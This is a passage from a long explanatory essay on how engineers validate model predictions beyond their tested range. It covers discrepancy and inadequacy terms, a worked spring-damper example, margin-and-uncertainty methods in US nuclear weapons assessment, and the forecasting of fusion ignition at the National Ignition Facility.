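Engineers can also ask several independent groups to model the same system and see how far their predictions differ. Forecasters do this with hurricane tracks, and analysts have done it for climate and long-term nuclear waste storage. King and colleagues expect the method to be used only for very high-priority problems because of its cost. A cheaper version compares a simplified model with a more detailed one under a few conditions close to those in which the model will be used.

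A wide spread among the models' predictions is a useful warning, because at most one of them can be right. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the predictions are accurate. King and colleagues note that the method indicates only how similar the models are and doesn't estimate their error. An analyst who treats the spread as the uncertainty assumes that the models' errors differ enough for the truth to fall within the range of their predictions.

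The three baseball fits fail this test. Their predicted times range from 4.84 to 5.12 seconds at 100 metres and from 8.4 to 10.0 seconds at 300 metres, and the true time lies outside the range in both cases. All three leave out the drag law, so they err in the same direction. Models by separate teams are probably more varied, but teams that learned from the same textbooks and calibrated to the same experiments may well leave out the same thing.

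### Attempts since 2025

Several recent papers try to make discrepancy terms extrapolate better. The most ambitious claim comes from Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, who aim to recover the true values of physical parameters, not just values that fit. They divide the discrepancy into parts:

δ = a(x) + b(x)(θ − θ*) + r.

Here θ* is the true value of the parameter, a(x) is the error that remains even at that value, the second term is the error from using a wrong value, and r is the error left out by a straight-line approximation in θ. For mirrors in machines that print computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light, they report predictions that were accurate at temperatures far above those in the training data and significantly better than those of existing calibration methods.

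The data alone still can't separate these parts. Li and Xiong prove that the separation is unique if the analyst fixes the average of a(x) over chosen regions in advance, and they suggest zero when she has no better information. Zero would be wrong for the baseball, because drag always lengthens the fall, and the method would put g near 8.7. Entering the correct average over 20 to 60 metres, about 0.18 seconds, would recover 9.81, but she would need to understand the drag already to know that figure. This still improves on the older method, because a specialist can argue about the average size of a known omission more easily than about the shape of an abstract curve.

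*Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026) uses physical knowledge to choose the variables a correction depends on. Its correction to a model of the energy that binds atomic nuclei depends on two electrical energies calculated within the model, not directly on the model's inputs. Prediction error fell by about 14 percent in a comparison on 885 validation nuclei. For a falling ball, the equivalent would be a correction that depends on speed instead of height. Such a correction should hold further from the measured conditions because speed causes the drag, but a gain on validation nuclei doesn't show that the method works for distant extrapolation.

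Another approach is to move outwards in small steps. *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) trains neural networks on a diffusion problem with a known exact solution. Each network predicts one step beyond its training range, and the prediction is added to its working history only if it is close enough to the exact answer. Predicting later times is easier than reconstructing earlier ones, because the solution becomes smoother as time passes. The difficulty of extrapolating therefore depends on direction as well as distance from the data. For a real system, each check would need an experiment, so the method amounts to enlarging the validation domain step by step and can't be used where the next experiment is impossible.

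None of this work gives a general method for carrying measured error to new conditions. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) finds progress on extrapolation error for models that place a less reliable component inside reliable physical equations, but says purely learned models still need significant research. Smyl's directions for future work include methods that would reliably signal when a prediction leaves the calibrated region, or widen its uncertainty.

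### Why the physics decides

King and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is "more of a physics endeavor than a statistics endeavor." They say that most of the methods extrapolate only known kinds of error, which have already appeared as disagreement between the model and experiment. If a mechanism has no visible effect at the tested doses, as in the reactor metals, a regression or a discrepancy term cannot extrapolate its effect to higher doses.

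A visible disagreement is useful for this reason. The drop times from the six-floor tower show that the model is missing something, and a physicist can look for it. Statistics can help her detect the pattern and choose the next experiment, and even a rough estimate of the uncertainty can show that a better model has reduced it. NAFEMS's *Predictions Outside the Validation Domain* describes how some engineering programmes handle the uncertainty that remains. They use structured expert judgement, such as Sandia National Laboratories' Predictive Capability Maturity Model, to record how far a prediction is from the validation data, how the analysts treated each source of uncertainty, and what risk the managers are accepting. Others can then inspect the judgement, though its quality still depends on the experts.

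For the falling balls, the physical remedy is to put air resistance into the equation of motion. A drag term makes the ball level off at a terminal velocity, which a correction added to the drop time does not. But the drag term still contains a friction coefficient that someone has to measure, and that coefficient has itself been tested only under certain conditions.

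## Predicting quantities that were never measured

The friction coefficient in the drag law depends on a ball's speed and smoothness, but not on the height of the drop. A large extrapolation in height can therefore require only a small extrapolation of the drag law. The imaginary baseball reached 27 metres per second after 60 metres and would never exceed about 33, so in a 300-metre drop the drag law only has to hold at speeds about a fifth higher than those tested. An engineer who measured the ball's drag in a wind tunnel at up to 35 metres per second could predict the 300-metre drop without using the drag law outside its tested range.

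In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) build a procedure on this idea and call it predictive validation. It applies when nobody has measured the quantity of interest in the conditions that matter. They regard this as the normal case, because nobody would need the prediction if the measurements existed.

### A reliable theory with a weaker part inside

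The procedure starts from a theory that nobody doubts in the conditions of the prediction, such as Newton's second law or the conservation of energy. Oliver and colleagues write it as

R(u, τ; r) = 0.

For a falling ball, R is Newton's second law, r is the scenario (the ball and the height of the drop), and the solution u gives the ball's height and speed at each moment. The symbol τ stands for a quantity that the theory needs but doesn't supply, which here is the drag force. The engineer fills the gap with an embedded model,

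τ ≈ τₘ(u; s, θ),

which is less reliable and often partly empirical. Its parameters θ, such as the friction coefficient, need calibration. Its scenario variables s can differ from r.

Oliver and colleagues argue that much of the justification for predicting beyond the data comes from the theory. A curve fitted to drop times has no support above the highest measured drop, whereas Newton's law holds at 300 metres for reasons independent of the tower tests. The embedded model lacks that independent support, so they require engineers to use it only within the range where it has been calibrated and tested.

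One of their examples is a building whose layout and loads may be unlike anything engineers have tested. But the embedded model describes the stress inside the material, and its limits depend on local conditions such as temperature and how far the material stretches. An engineer can solve the equations for the new building and check that no part of the material stretches further than test samples have.

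This is a better reason to trust an extrapolation than a good statistical fit, but it works only if the engineer knows which variables limit the embedded model. For example, testing a smooth ball in a wind tunnel doesn't test a rough one at any speed. Oliver and colleagues say that identifying these variables is straightforward for some embedded models and a hard research problem for others.

### Placing the error at its source

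An embedded model is usually somewhat wrong even within its tested range, and the engineer needs to know how much this affects the prediction. The method of Kennedy and O'Hagan adds a discrepancy term to the model's output. If y is the measured quantity and Y is the formula that calculates it from the solution, then

y = Y(u, τₘ; r) + δ.

The quantity of interest q needs a discrepancy of its own:

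q = Q(u, τₘ; r) + δ′.

Measurements of y can determine δ. There are no measurements of q, so nobody can fit δ′, or test a guess at it.

Suppose a machine's core produces heat that flows through a casing into the air. We want to know the core's temperature, but the only thermometer is on the casing. The model predicts a casing 50 degrees warmer than the air and a core 500 degrees warmer than the casing, but the thermometer reads 5 degrees more than predicted. If the core produces 10 percent more heat than in the model, both differences grow by 10 percent and the core is 55 degrees hotter than predicted. If instead the air cools the casing less well than in the model, the core is only 5 degrees hotter than predicted. A discrepancy term fitted to the thermometer reading would be 5 degrees in both cases.

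Oliver and colleagues avoid this by putting an inadequacy term, εₘ, inside the embedded model, where the error arises:

R(u, τₘ + εₘ; r) = 0

y = Y(u, τₘ + εₘ; r)

q = Q(u, τₘ + εₘ; r)

The same εₘ now affects both the measured quantity, y, and the quantity of interest, q. Measurements of y therefore provide information about εₘ, which the equations carry through to q. If the doubtful part of the machine's model is the cooling law, the engineer puts εₘ in that law, and the model predicts a core about 5 degrees hotter.

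But she has to know that the heat output is right. If she blames the wrong component, the equations will carry the error through to the core. She could check the heat output with a second measurement, such as the heat carried away by the air.

The term εₘ is usually random, even when the process it describes is not, because it represents what the engineer doesn't know about the embedded model's errors. She can still constrain it with what she does know. For example, heat should never flow from the cold air into the hot casing, so no value of εₘ should allow that.

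### From calibration to a prediction

Predictive validation has three steps. The engineer first calibrates the embedded model and its inadequacy term together, using Bayes' theorem:

p(θ, α | data) ∝ p(θ, α) × L(data | θ, α).

Here θ contains the embedded model's parameters and α those of the inadequacy term. The prior, p(θ, α), represents what she believed about them before seeing the measurements, and the likelihood L is the probability of the measurements given θ and α. The updated distribution is the normalized product of the prior and the likelihood. Calibration makes the model fit the data as well as it can, but the fit may still be poor.

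The next step is therefore to check whether each measurement is a plausible outcome of the calibrated model, including those used in the calibration. For each one, the model gives a probability distribution of possible readings. The engineer finds the smallest set of most probable readings that contains the actual one. If this credible set has probability β, the measurement scores

γ = 1 − β,

which is the probability the model assigns to readings less plausible than the one observed. For a bell-shaped distribution, a reading two standard deviations from the centre scores about 0.05, and one nearly five away scores one in a million. Oliver and colleagues suggest treating a reading as implausible if it scores below a tolerance such as 0.05 or 0.01. They calculate the set relative to a reference distribution, so that the score of an oscillation doesn't depend on whether the engineer records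 its frequency or its period.

In ordinary validation, an expert usually has to decide how much disagreement between model and data is acceptable. Here that limit comes from the stated uncertainties. The check therefore detects overconfidence but not vagueness, since a model with a very wide inadequacy term would pass easily. Oliver and colleagues leave it to the decision-maker to judge whether a prediction is precise enough to use.

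Passing the check means only that the data have not yet ruled the model out. The engineer still has to make a predictive assessment, judging whether the tests were demanding enough for this particular prediction. Part of the assessment is sensitivity analysis. If the quantity of interest depends strongly on a parameter that none of the data constrain, the prediction relies on what the engineer already believed about that parameter. This is harmless for the speed of light, but not for the rate of a poorly understood chemical reaction.

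The same can happen to a whole embedded model. It might omit a dependence on temperature that the laboratory tests could not reveal because they all took place at one temperature. Tests on larger assemblies might cover a range of temperatures but still pass because they measure something the embedded model barely affects. The engineer would then have many successful tests but no evidence that the embedded model is accurate at other temperatures.

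Assessors also have to confirm that each embedded model stays within its tested range in the new scenario. Oliver and colleagues give no general method for the assessment because it depends on specialist knowledge of each embedded model.

### A mass on a spring

Their worked example is a mass attached to a spring and a damper, a device that resists motion like a shock absorber in a car. Newton's second law, with the simplest embedded models for the two forces, gives

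m x″ = −k x − c x′,

where x is the position of the mass, x′ its velocity and x″ its acceleration. The spring's stiffness k and the damping coefficient c are unknown. The mass starts at rest at x = 4. The modeller has eight position readings for a mass of 1 and eight for a mass of 2, taken at times 1 to 8, with a measurement error of 0.01 (one standard deviation). She has to predict the maximum velocity of a mass of 5, so both the quantity and the mass are new.

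Oliver and colleagues generated the readings from equations that the modeller doesn't know. In these equations k is 3, and the damping coefficient falls below 1 as the damper's fluid warms up. They then consider three possible states of the modeller's knowledge, each of which leads to a different conclusion.

Suppose first that she is confident in both embedded models, so she adds no inadequacy term. Calibrating on the readings for mass 1 gives k of about 2.95 and c of about 0.8, with very little uncertainty in either. But the scores for the readings at times 2, 6 and 8 are about one in a million or less. The misfits are only about 0.05, which is small compared with a swing that starts at 4 but far too large for an error of 0.01 to explain.

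Oliver and colleagues reject this model for prediction. The modeller can't explain the misfits, so she can't estimate how large they would be at mass 5. The prediction would in fact have been good. With k at 2.95 and c at 0.8, the linear equations give a top speed of about 2.64, while the hidden equations give about 2.61. But she couldn't have known this, and her stated uncertainty would probably have been too small to include the true value.

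Now suppose she has noticed that the damper gets warm as it moves. She knows that the constant coefficient is wrong and roughly why, but not how damping depends on temperature. She treats the logarithm of c as normally distributed and estimates its mean and spread from the data. In this hierarchical model, calibration produces a distribution for c instead of a single best value. If c had one true value, more readings would reduce the uncertainty about it towards zero. Here, some spread remains however many readings she takes, because no constant value can reproduce them all.

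With the random coefficient, no reading for either mass 1 or mass 2 scores below about 0.4, even though she didn't use mass 2 in the calibration.

To extend the prediction to mass 5, she needs a reason to think that the inadequacy term will still be wide enough there. She hypothesizes that a heavier mass released from the same point moves more slowly, so it heats the damper less and the coefficient varies less. If so, the spread she estimated at mass 1 should be more than wide enough at mass 5. To test this, she recalibrates using only the data for mass 2. The fitted standard deviation of c falls from about 0.041 to 0.023, as she expected. Oliver and colleagues conclude that she has good reason to trust the prediction, and the true top speed lies within the range to which her model gives reasonable probability.

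The fitted spread of 0.041 describes the different constant values that would reproduce the readings one at a time, not the size of the change in the real damper. If the fluid starts at the temperature of its surroundings, the hidden equations make the coefficient fall from 1 to roughly 0.72 for mass 1 and to roughly 0.84 for mass 5. The variation still shrinks as the mass grows, so her hypothesis is true of the hidden system.

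### Why the middle state permits no prediction

In the third case, which lies between these two, the modeller knows that the damping model is inadequate but has no idea why. She can fit the same random coefficient to the same readings, get the same scores, and see the spread fall from 0.041 to 0.023. But Oliver and colleagues say that she can't extrapolate with confidence, whatever the calibration and the checks show.

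She has no evidence of how the error behaves at a mass of 5. Suppose the damper's seal gripped unevenly under heavy loads, but the effect was negligible at masses of 1 and 2. The spread would fall between those two masses as the heating effect weakened, then rise at heavier masses as the seal began to grip. From the readings alone, she couldn't tell this damper from one that only warms up. A downward trend through two points is no better a basis for extrapolating than the error curves fitted by an analyst who didn't know why her model was wrong.

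Noticing the warm damper lets the modeller use the comparison of the two masses to test a specific mechanism, without any new position readings. From that mechanism she can predict what happens at mass 5 as well as mass 2. She could still be wrong, since the seal might grip at mass 5 in a damper that also warms up, but she has given a reason that a specialist can examine and dispute.

If a decision can't wait, a modeller who doesn't know the mechanism can still offer a rough prediction with a wide margin, which is often better than none. She could double the fitted spread, for example, and hope that it covers the truth. She would be guessing the size of that margin, though, so it seems right to describe it as a guess and not as a validated uncertainty.

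### How hard a test the example is

The example shows the logic clearly, but it is an easy test of the procedure. The top speed at mass 5 depends mainly on the spring and the mass, so raising the damping coefficient from 0.8 to 1.0 would lower it by less than 4 percent. The same change would more than halve the swing that remains at time 8 for mass 1. The readings are therefore much more sensitive to damping than the prediction is, which is what a predictive assessment should look for. In real problems, the prediction may be more sensitive than the data, as when the data come from mild conditions and the prediction concerns severe ones.

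The plausibility scores are also surprisingly high. If the model's uncertainty were exactly right, about six of the 16 readings would score below 0.4. None did, so the inadequacy term is probably wider than it needs to be, and the high scores are evidence of caution more than accuracy. Oliver and colleagues intend the prediction to be conservative, and overestimating uncertainty is safer than underestimating it.

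The modeller tested her hypothesis by doubling the mass, then applied it to a mass two and a half times the doubled mass. The simulated damper had no other mechanism that could interfere, but a real one might.

### Comparing calibrations instead

An earlier approach uses no inadequacy term. In *A systematic approach to model validation based on Bayesian updates and prediction related rejection criteria* (2008), Babuska, Nobile and Tempone worked on a challenge problem from a 2006 Sandia National Laboratories workshop. They fitted several models to the initial information, rejected in stages those that performed badly in further experiments, and finally gave a probability of failure with a measure of confidence in it.

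According to Oliver and colleagues, the main difficulty was a material whose stiffness varied from place to place in an unknown way. Babuska and colleagues expected to be able to fit their model to each experiment separately, but the fits could disagree. They used each fit to predict the quantity of interest and compared the predictions. If the predictions were close, the disagreement between the fits didn't matter for the decision.

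This method has the considerable advantage of judging a model's faults by their effect on the number someone will use. Its weakness, according to Oliver and colleagues, is that many engineering models can't match even one experiment. The spring with constant damping is one of them. If we fitted it separately to masses 1 and 2 and compared the predicted top speeds, we would ignore the misfits that remained within each set of readings, so the predictions might agree and both be wrong.

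### Embedded terms in larger problems

The inadequacy term in the spring example was a single random coefficient. *Representing model inadequacy* (Morrison, Oliver and Moser, 2016) builds a much more elaborate one for the burning of hydrogen. It uses a detailed model with 21 chemical reactions and a simpler version with five, which needs less computation. In one test, the simpler model underestimated the final temperature by about 600 kelvin.

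Their correction adds two imaginary substances, one made of hydrogen and one of oxygen, that can hold atoms the simpler model doesn't track properly. Reactions with random rates move atoms between these and the real substances. Every version of the corrected model conserves atoms and energy and keeps all concentrations from going negative. The theory therefore restricts the correction, whereas a statistical curve added to the output could easily fail to conserve atoms. The correction has 42 random coefficients, and the distribution of each must be estimated.

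Morrison and colleagues calibrated the correction on nine starting conditions, using three fuel mixtures, each at 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400 kelvin. Of 360 readings, 14 scored 0.01 or less, when chance alone would produce about four. One fell below the stricter threshold that allows for the number of readings. They thought this meant the correction might need minor refinement, though applying the rule strictly would mean rejecting the model. The low scores were disproportionately at the first and last times, which suggested that some of the random rates should depend on temperature.

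They then predicted the outcome for a mixture richer in fuel than any they had used, at 1,150 kelvin, and every reading scored above 0.01. This is a success outside the calibrated range, but a modest one. The new condition was only half a step beyond the edge of the tested grid in both mixture and temperature. The test predicted the same concentrations and temperatures they had used for calibration, not a new quantity. The readings also came from the detailed model rather than a real flame.

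A recent application, *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (Portone, White and Hart, 2025), extrapolates further from its data in a study of a contaminant moving through uneven ground. Its equation for the average concentration conserves the contaminant but needs an embedded model for dispersion, the spreading caused by variations in flow speed. An adjustable mathematical operator represents the uncertainty in the dispersion model. The simulated data came from a single well 1.4 units along a 4-unit stretch of ground, at times up to 0.2. The quantity to be predicted was the concentration at the far end at time 1.5.

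Calibration shifted the most probable prediction of the downstream concentration towards the true value and cut the prediction's variance to about a third. But the inferred position of the contaminant's source remained clearly biased, which would have misled someone looking for the leak. So an improved prediction of one unmeasured quantity is poor evidence that the model's other outputs are right.

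Portone and colleagues also had to trade physical realism for flexibility. A simple operator guaranteed that concentrations never became negative, but it couldn't represent the dispersion well enough. They replaced it with a more flexible one, which gave impossible negative concentrations in about 2 percent of the calibrated predictions. They found that the dispersion assumption accounted for most of the remaining uncertainty, so further work should focus on it. Engineers can use this kind of analysis even before they have any data, by giving the operator a range of physically reasonable behaviour and seeing how much the prediction changes.

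This work still depends on a specialist who understands the component. Portone and colleagues say that no general approach to building these representations exists and that one may not be feasible. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* listed broadly applicable techniques as a research need in 2014. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) also treats embedded corrections as more physically informed than corrections to outputs, partly because they let engineers attribute a misfit to a specific component. But that attribution is reliable only if the engineers have put corrections in the components at fault.

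### Unrecognised phenomena and false theories

Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that their process can't account for a phenomenon nobody has recognised, because no embedded model will represent it and no inadequacy term will allow for it. The quantity of interest might depend strongly on this phenomenon while the measured quantities don't depend on it at all, in which case all the plausibility checks would pass. Sensitivity analysis wouldn't help either, because an engineer can only vary what is in the model, so she couldn't discover that her tests were insufficient.

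In the spring example, the modeller assumes that no forces other than the spring and the damper matter. Suppose the mass slides on a rail that binds only under a load of 4 or more. The readings for masses 1 and 2 would be the same as before, and the fitted spread would still fall from 0.041 to 0.023. Her hypothesis about the warming fluid would still be correct. But the rail would slow the mass of 5, so her validated prediction could be much too high.

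A false theory causes the same problem. The process assumes the reliable theory and any other outside knowledge without testing them separately. The extrapolation depends on them, so an error in either affects every later step. For instance, if the modeller wrongly believed that the spring was perfectly linear, calibration could attribute some of the spring's error to the damper and then carry it to mass 5 as if it were damping.

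For a sliding mass, Newton's law is an unlikely source of such an error. The claim that the equations include every force and process that matters is usually more doubtful, and it is much harder to establish than any single law in them. Oliver and colleagues therefore particularly value experiments on the actual system, which can reveal phenomena that nobody anticipated. For a mass on a spring, someone can attach a mass of 5 and watch, but the procedure is most useful where nobody can run that kind of test before the decision.

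## Two large extrapolations: nuclear weapons and fusion ignition

Since its last nuclear test, in September 1992, the United States has had to judge its nuclear weapons without exploding one. Every year, the directors of its three weapons laboratories write to the Secretary of Energy to say whether the weapons are safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume testing to be sure. Physicists at one of these laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, also had to predict whether a giant laser would ignite fusion fuel. They could test that prediction, and it proved badly wrong, though later predictions succeeded.

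### Assessing weapons without exploding them

The National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA (2022), oversees the laboratories and bases the assessment on simulations, records of past nuclear tests, modern experiments and regular examination of the weapons and their parts. Engineers can test much of a weapon directly. In flight tests, for example, they replace the nuclear explosive with instruments that transmit data. But they depend on simulations, records of past tests and experiments on parts of the process to assess the nuclear explosion.

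The records cover approximately 1,200 US tests, according to the National Research Council's *QMU and the RRW Program* (2009), but only a small fraction bear directly on any one warhead. These include tests with an unexpected yield or none at all, which are valuable because they show where a design stops working. The instruments mostly recorded overall results such as the total energy released, so a simulation could match a test's results and still be wrong about the steps that produced them.

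Some of those steps are poorly understood. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, another chapter of the same review, describes four "knobs" in the simulation codes, adjustable numbers that stand in for processes physicists can't yet model in detail. Users set them to match past tests and experiments on similar devices. Each knob is in effect a model within the simulation, and nobody fully knows where it stops being accurate. The council considers the knobs the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion.

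### Margins and cliffs

In 2001 the laboratories began to organise this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), a review written for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, explains the method using the example of a petrol engine. If the spark is too weak, the fuel doesn't burn. Once the spark is strong enough, the energy released hardly depends on it. A graph of energy against spark strength therefore has a cliff, and the engineer has to keep the spark well above the strength at which the cliff occurs. A thermonuclear weapon has a similar cliff, because its first stage has to release enough energy to drive the second.

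The National Research Council defines the margin M as the distance from the edge and U as the total uncertainty:

M = V − T

U = U₁ + U₂

V is the best estimate of the weakest output in normal operation, T is the best estimate of the threshold, and U₁ and U₂ are the uncertainties in V and T. Suppose an engine's weakest spark is 50 millijoules but could be 6 lower, and the fuel needs 20 but could need 4 more. The margin M is 50 − 20 = 30, the uncertainty U is 6 + 4 = 10, and the ratio M/U is 3. Any ratio above 1 means the weakest credible spark exceeds the highest credible threshold.

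The ratio is less exact than it looks. Eardley and colleagues subtract the uncertainty before they calculate the margin, which would give the same engine a ratio of 2. The National Research Council also found that the laboratories had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two. The shape of the uncertainty matters even more. If the 10 millijoules is one standard deviation of a bell curve, the engine fails about once in 740 attempts. If it is the half-width of a Lorentzian, a curve with much longer tails, the engine fails about once in ten. Eardley and colleagues say that there are too few data to determine these curves for a weapon's nuclear components, so specialists estimate them from simulation and judgement.

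### What the reviewers accepted and criticised

Both reviews supported the method. Eardley and colleagues called it highly promising but unfinished, and wanted the laboratories to identify every failure mode and locate every cliff. Four years later the National Research Council judged it "a sound and valuable framework", mainly because it makes designers state their uncertainties and shows managers where more research would help most. The council also said that the method can't certify a warhead by itself and will depend on expert judgement for the foreseeable future.

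The council's main criticism was that the laboratories had put most of their effort into varying the codes' inputs, and it later made the same criticism of practitioners in general. The laboratories didn't estimate numerical error in practice, so they could blame the physics for a mismatch caused by a grid that was too coarse. The codes also left out some phenomena that specialists already thought might be important. The council saw no way to judge a simulation's accuracy in a new case without relying heavily on experts.

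If so much depends on experts, their record matters. Eardley and colleagues suggested counting the tests that had surprised the people who planned them. From informal conversations, not a search of the archive, they guessed about 24 out of 1,200, or 2 percent. They thought this probably overstated the risk for current weapons, because designers have tested and analyzed those more carefully than earlier ones. This is reasonable, but the figure could also be too low, because designers in the testing era could correct their ideas after each surprising test and their successors can't.

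### Keeping designs close to the tests

The National Research Council concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if it was "close" to designs they had tested. It preferred a design between two successful ones, and wanted the important margins to exceed about three times the uncertainty. A small change towards a point where the warhead would fail can be worse than a large change away from it. Increasing the margin on yield may also reduce a margin on safety.

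The laboratories had no accepted measure of closeness. The council suggested adapting statistical distances that account for how widely each property varies, but expected expert judgement to remain a substantial part of any answer. Engineers have the same difficulty defining a validation domain, and the laboratories haven't resolved it despite a much larger budget.

A proposed replacement for a missile warhead was the main test of these ideas. Designers of earlier missile warheads minimised size and weight, which left smaller margins than a heavy bomb has. The new warhead could be heavier for its yield, so its designers started from tested designs and added margin. According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution*, JASON found that the laboratories had fully tested the nuclear components in earlier years. JASON still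 judged that the design wasn't yet ready for certification without a test. If a design this close to tested ones wasn't ready, a truly new design would have little chance of being certified without a test.

A weapon changes from its tested condition even if nobody modifies it, because plutonium is radioactive and slowly damages its own structure. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reports that tests before 2010 showed no degradation that mattered to weapons, but that some effects of ageing have appeared since. These changes are gradual and don't cast doubt on present performance, but JASON warns against relying on statistical analysis of historical data not collected for this purpose. It wants the laboratories to experiment on plutonium, without a nuclear explosion, at a new facility by 2030 if possible and 2035 at the latest.

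President Trump ordered a resumption of nuclear testing in October 2025, but a State Department official told senators the following March that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like (Reuters, *State Dept*, 2026). In May 2026 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, said the laboratories had again certified the weapons and there was no technical need for explosive tests (TASS, the Russian state news agency, *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*). The people who make that judgement probably know more about the subject than anyone else, but no full test has checked their assessments for more than three decades, so there is no recent measurement of how often they are wrong.

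### A failed prediction of ignition

Livermore's National Ignition Facility gives some idea of how such codes perform far from their tests. Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* describes the facility's express purpose as validating the nuclear weapons codes. The facility's laser heats the inside of a small cylinder, filling it with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a capsule about two millimetres wide and drive the rest inwards, compressing the fuel, a mix of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Ignition means the fusion reactions release more energy than the laser delivered.

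Models developed through years of experiments at lower energies predicted ignition at 1.8 megajoules, according to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*. That is 15 times the 120 kilojoules that *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) gives for Livermore's earlier Nova laser. The three-year ignition campaign ended in September 2012 without achieving ignition. Simulations had predicted up to ten times as many neutrons, which fusion releases, as the instruments recorded.

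Physicists then looked for what the simulations had missed. Clark (2015), in *Three-dimensional simulations of low foot and high foot implosion experiments*, recalculated a March 2012 shot with known imperfections added, including uneven X-rays, roughness on the capsule's surface and the "tent", a thin membrane that holds the capsule in place. Kustowski and colleagues reproduce the results.

| What the simulation included | Neutrons (10¹⁴) | Ratio to measurement |
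|---|---|---|
| No imperfections | 330 | 79 |
| Uneven X-rays only | 39 | 9 |
| Tent only | 22 | 5 |
| All imperfections, in two dimensions | 11 | 2.6 |
| All imperfections, in three dimensions | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| Measured | 4.2 | 1 |

The tent did the most damage in this shot because it injected fingers of cold fuel into the hot centre. In two-dimensional simulations, uneven X-rays alone cut the yield by a factor of about 8, the tent by 15 and roughness by 5. Multiplying these gives a factor of 600, but the three together cut the yield by a factor of 30 in the same simulations. An analyst who had measured each error separately would have needed the full simulation to find their combined effect.

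Livermore also changed the experiment to suit the model. The new "high-foot" design, named for the stronger start of its laser pulse, reduced the capsule's radius by a factor of about 35, while the old design aimed for 45. In slides from Livermore, Edwards (2014) says the aim was an implosion that physicists understood and that performed close to simulations. But in a high-foot shot from September 2013, Clark found that the causes of lost yield had switched order. Uneven X-rays now cut the simulated yield by a factor of 20, and the tent by only a factor of 5. A correction fitted to the tent's effect in 2012 would have transferred badly to the next design.

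Laser Focus World's *NRC panel offers strategy for inertial fusion* reports that a National Research Council panel traced the discrepancies to the models' origin in weapons physics. The failure is weak evidence against the weapons assessments, because conditions in a millimetre-sized capsule are far from those in which past tests constrained the codes. It is stronger evidence for keeping new warheads similar to old ones.

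Later forecasts overestimated the energy needed. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (July 2022) reports that physicists had once predicted ignition at 1 megajoule, and that estimates had since risen to 5 to 10 megajoules. In December 2022, the facility achieved ignition with 2.05 megajoules.

### Forecasting the December 2022 shot

By then Livermore had made many intermediate changes, including diamond capsules and larger targets. In August 2021 a shot that used about 1.9 megajoules of laser energy released 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy. Attempts to repeat it showed that the result was extremely sensitive to small differences between shots, including differences in capsule quality. For the next design, the team raised the laser energy by about 8 percent and made the capsule slightly thicker.

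Kustowski and colleagues used the disappointing repeats to forecast the new design's performance. They described each implosion with eight inputs, such as the unevenness of the X-rays and the amount of capsule material mixed into the fuel. Nobody can measure most of these directly, so the team inferred them from measurements, including the neutron yield, the temperature and the shape of the hot centre. The inference needed about a million evaluations of the model, far too many for the full simulation, so they trained a neural network on about 30,000 simulations to imitate its results quickly.

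This gave a set of plausible inputs for each past shot and showed how much the inputs varied from shot to shot. To predict how the new design would perform, the team ran a few dozen new simulations, adjusted the network to match them, and ran it on inputs with the same variation. The calculation gave a 48 percent probability of ignition, compared with 7 percent for the August 2021 design.

The team used the equations to carry this variation through to the new capsule, as with an inadequacy term inside an embedded model. They still had to assume that the defects would vary as they had before, which was much safer for an 8 percent increase in energy than it would have been for Nova's 15-fold step.

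On 5 December 2022, the shot released 3.15 megajoules. Spears, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*, published in *Science*, report that their model had given ignition a probability above 70 percent before the shot. This is higher than the earlier 48 percent, and Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition* also gives the forecast from a week before the shot as around 50 percent. The higher figure may come from a different version of the model or a different way of counting. A single success can't settle which forecast was better calibrated, since it favours 74 percent over 48 by a factor of only about 1.5. Both were much more useful than a forecast of 5 to 10 megajoules.

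Kustowski and colleagues say that later shots with the same laser energy agreed with the predictions. Their forecasts for untested designs were still wide. For one design, the middle half of the predicted yields ran from 2.8 to 7.3 megajoules.

### Conditions behind the successes

Physicists knew the governing laws as well in 2012 as in 2022, so knowing them wasn't enough to make the first prediction right. It did help them trace the error. Since nobody doubted the conservation of energy, the neutron shortfall had to have a specific cause, such as the tent, which physicists could add to the simulation before comparing its output with the data.

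The two programmes guard against model error in different ways. Livermore's fusion team had almost no margin, because near ignition a small change in conditions makes a large difference to the yield. But it could fire about ten full-scale shots a year and correct its model after each. The weapons assessors can't correct their models with a full explosion, so they need large margins and designs close to the tested ones. An engineer with neither frequent corrections nor a wide margin would have much less reason for confidence, however good her codes were.

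Both programmes also benefit from modelling systems that don't react to predictions, an assumption engineers seldom need to state. Plutonium ages at the same rate whatever the assessors conclude, and the defects in a capsule don't depend on which defects the code represents well. Errors measured in past shots therefore remain relevant to the next one as long as the design and manufacture change only a little. This would not be true of a model that included people who read its forecasts and changed their plans, or an opponent who searched for whatever it left out.

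## Failures caused by phenomena the model left out

Livermore's physicists fired the laser again, compared the results with their ignition simulations, and discovered what the simulations had left out. On other projects, the first clear sign of an omission was damage to the real structure. Statistical checks can miss such omissions, so it matters how they arise and who could have noticed them.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

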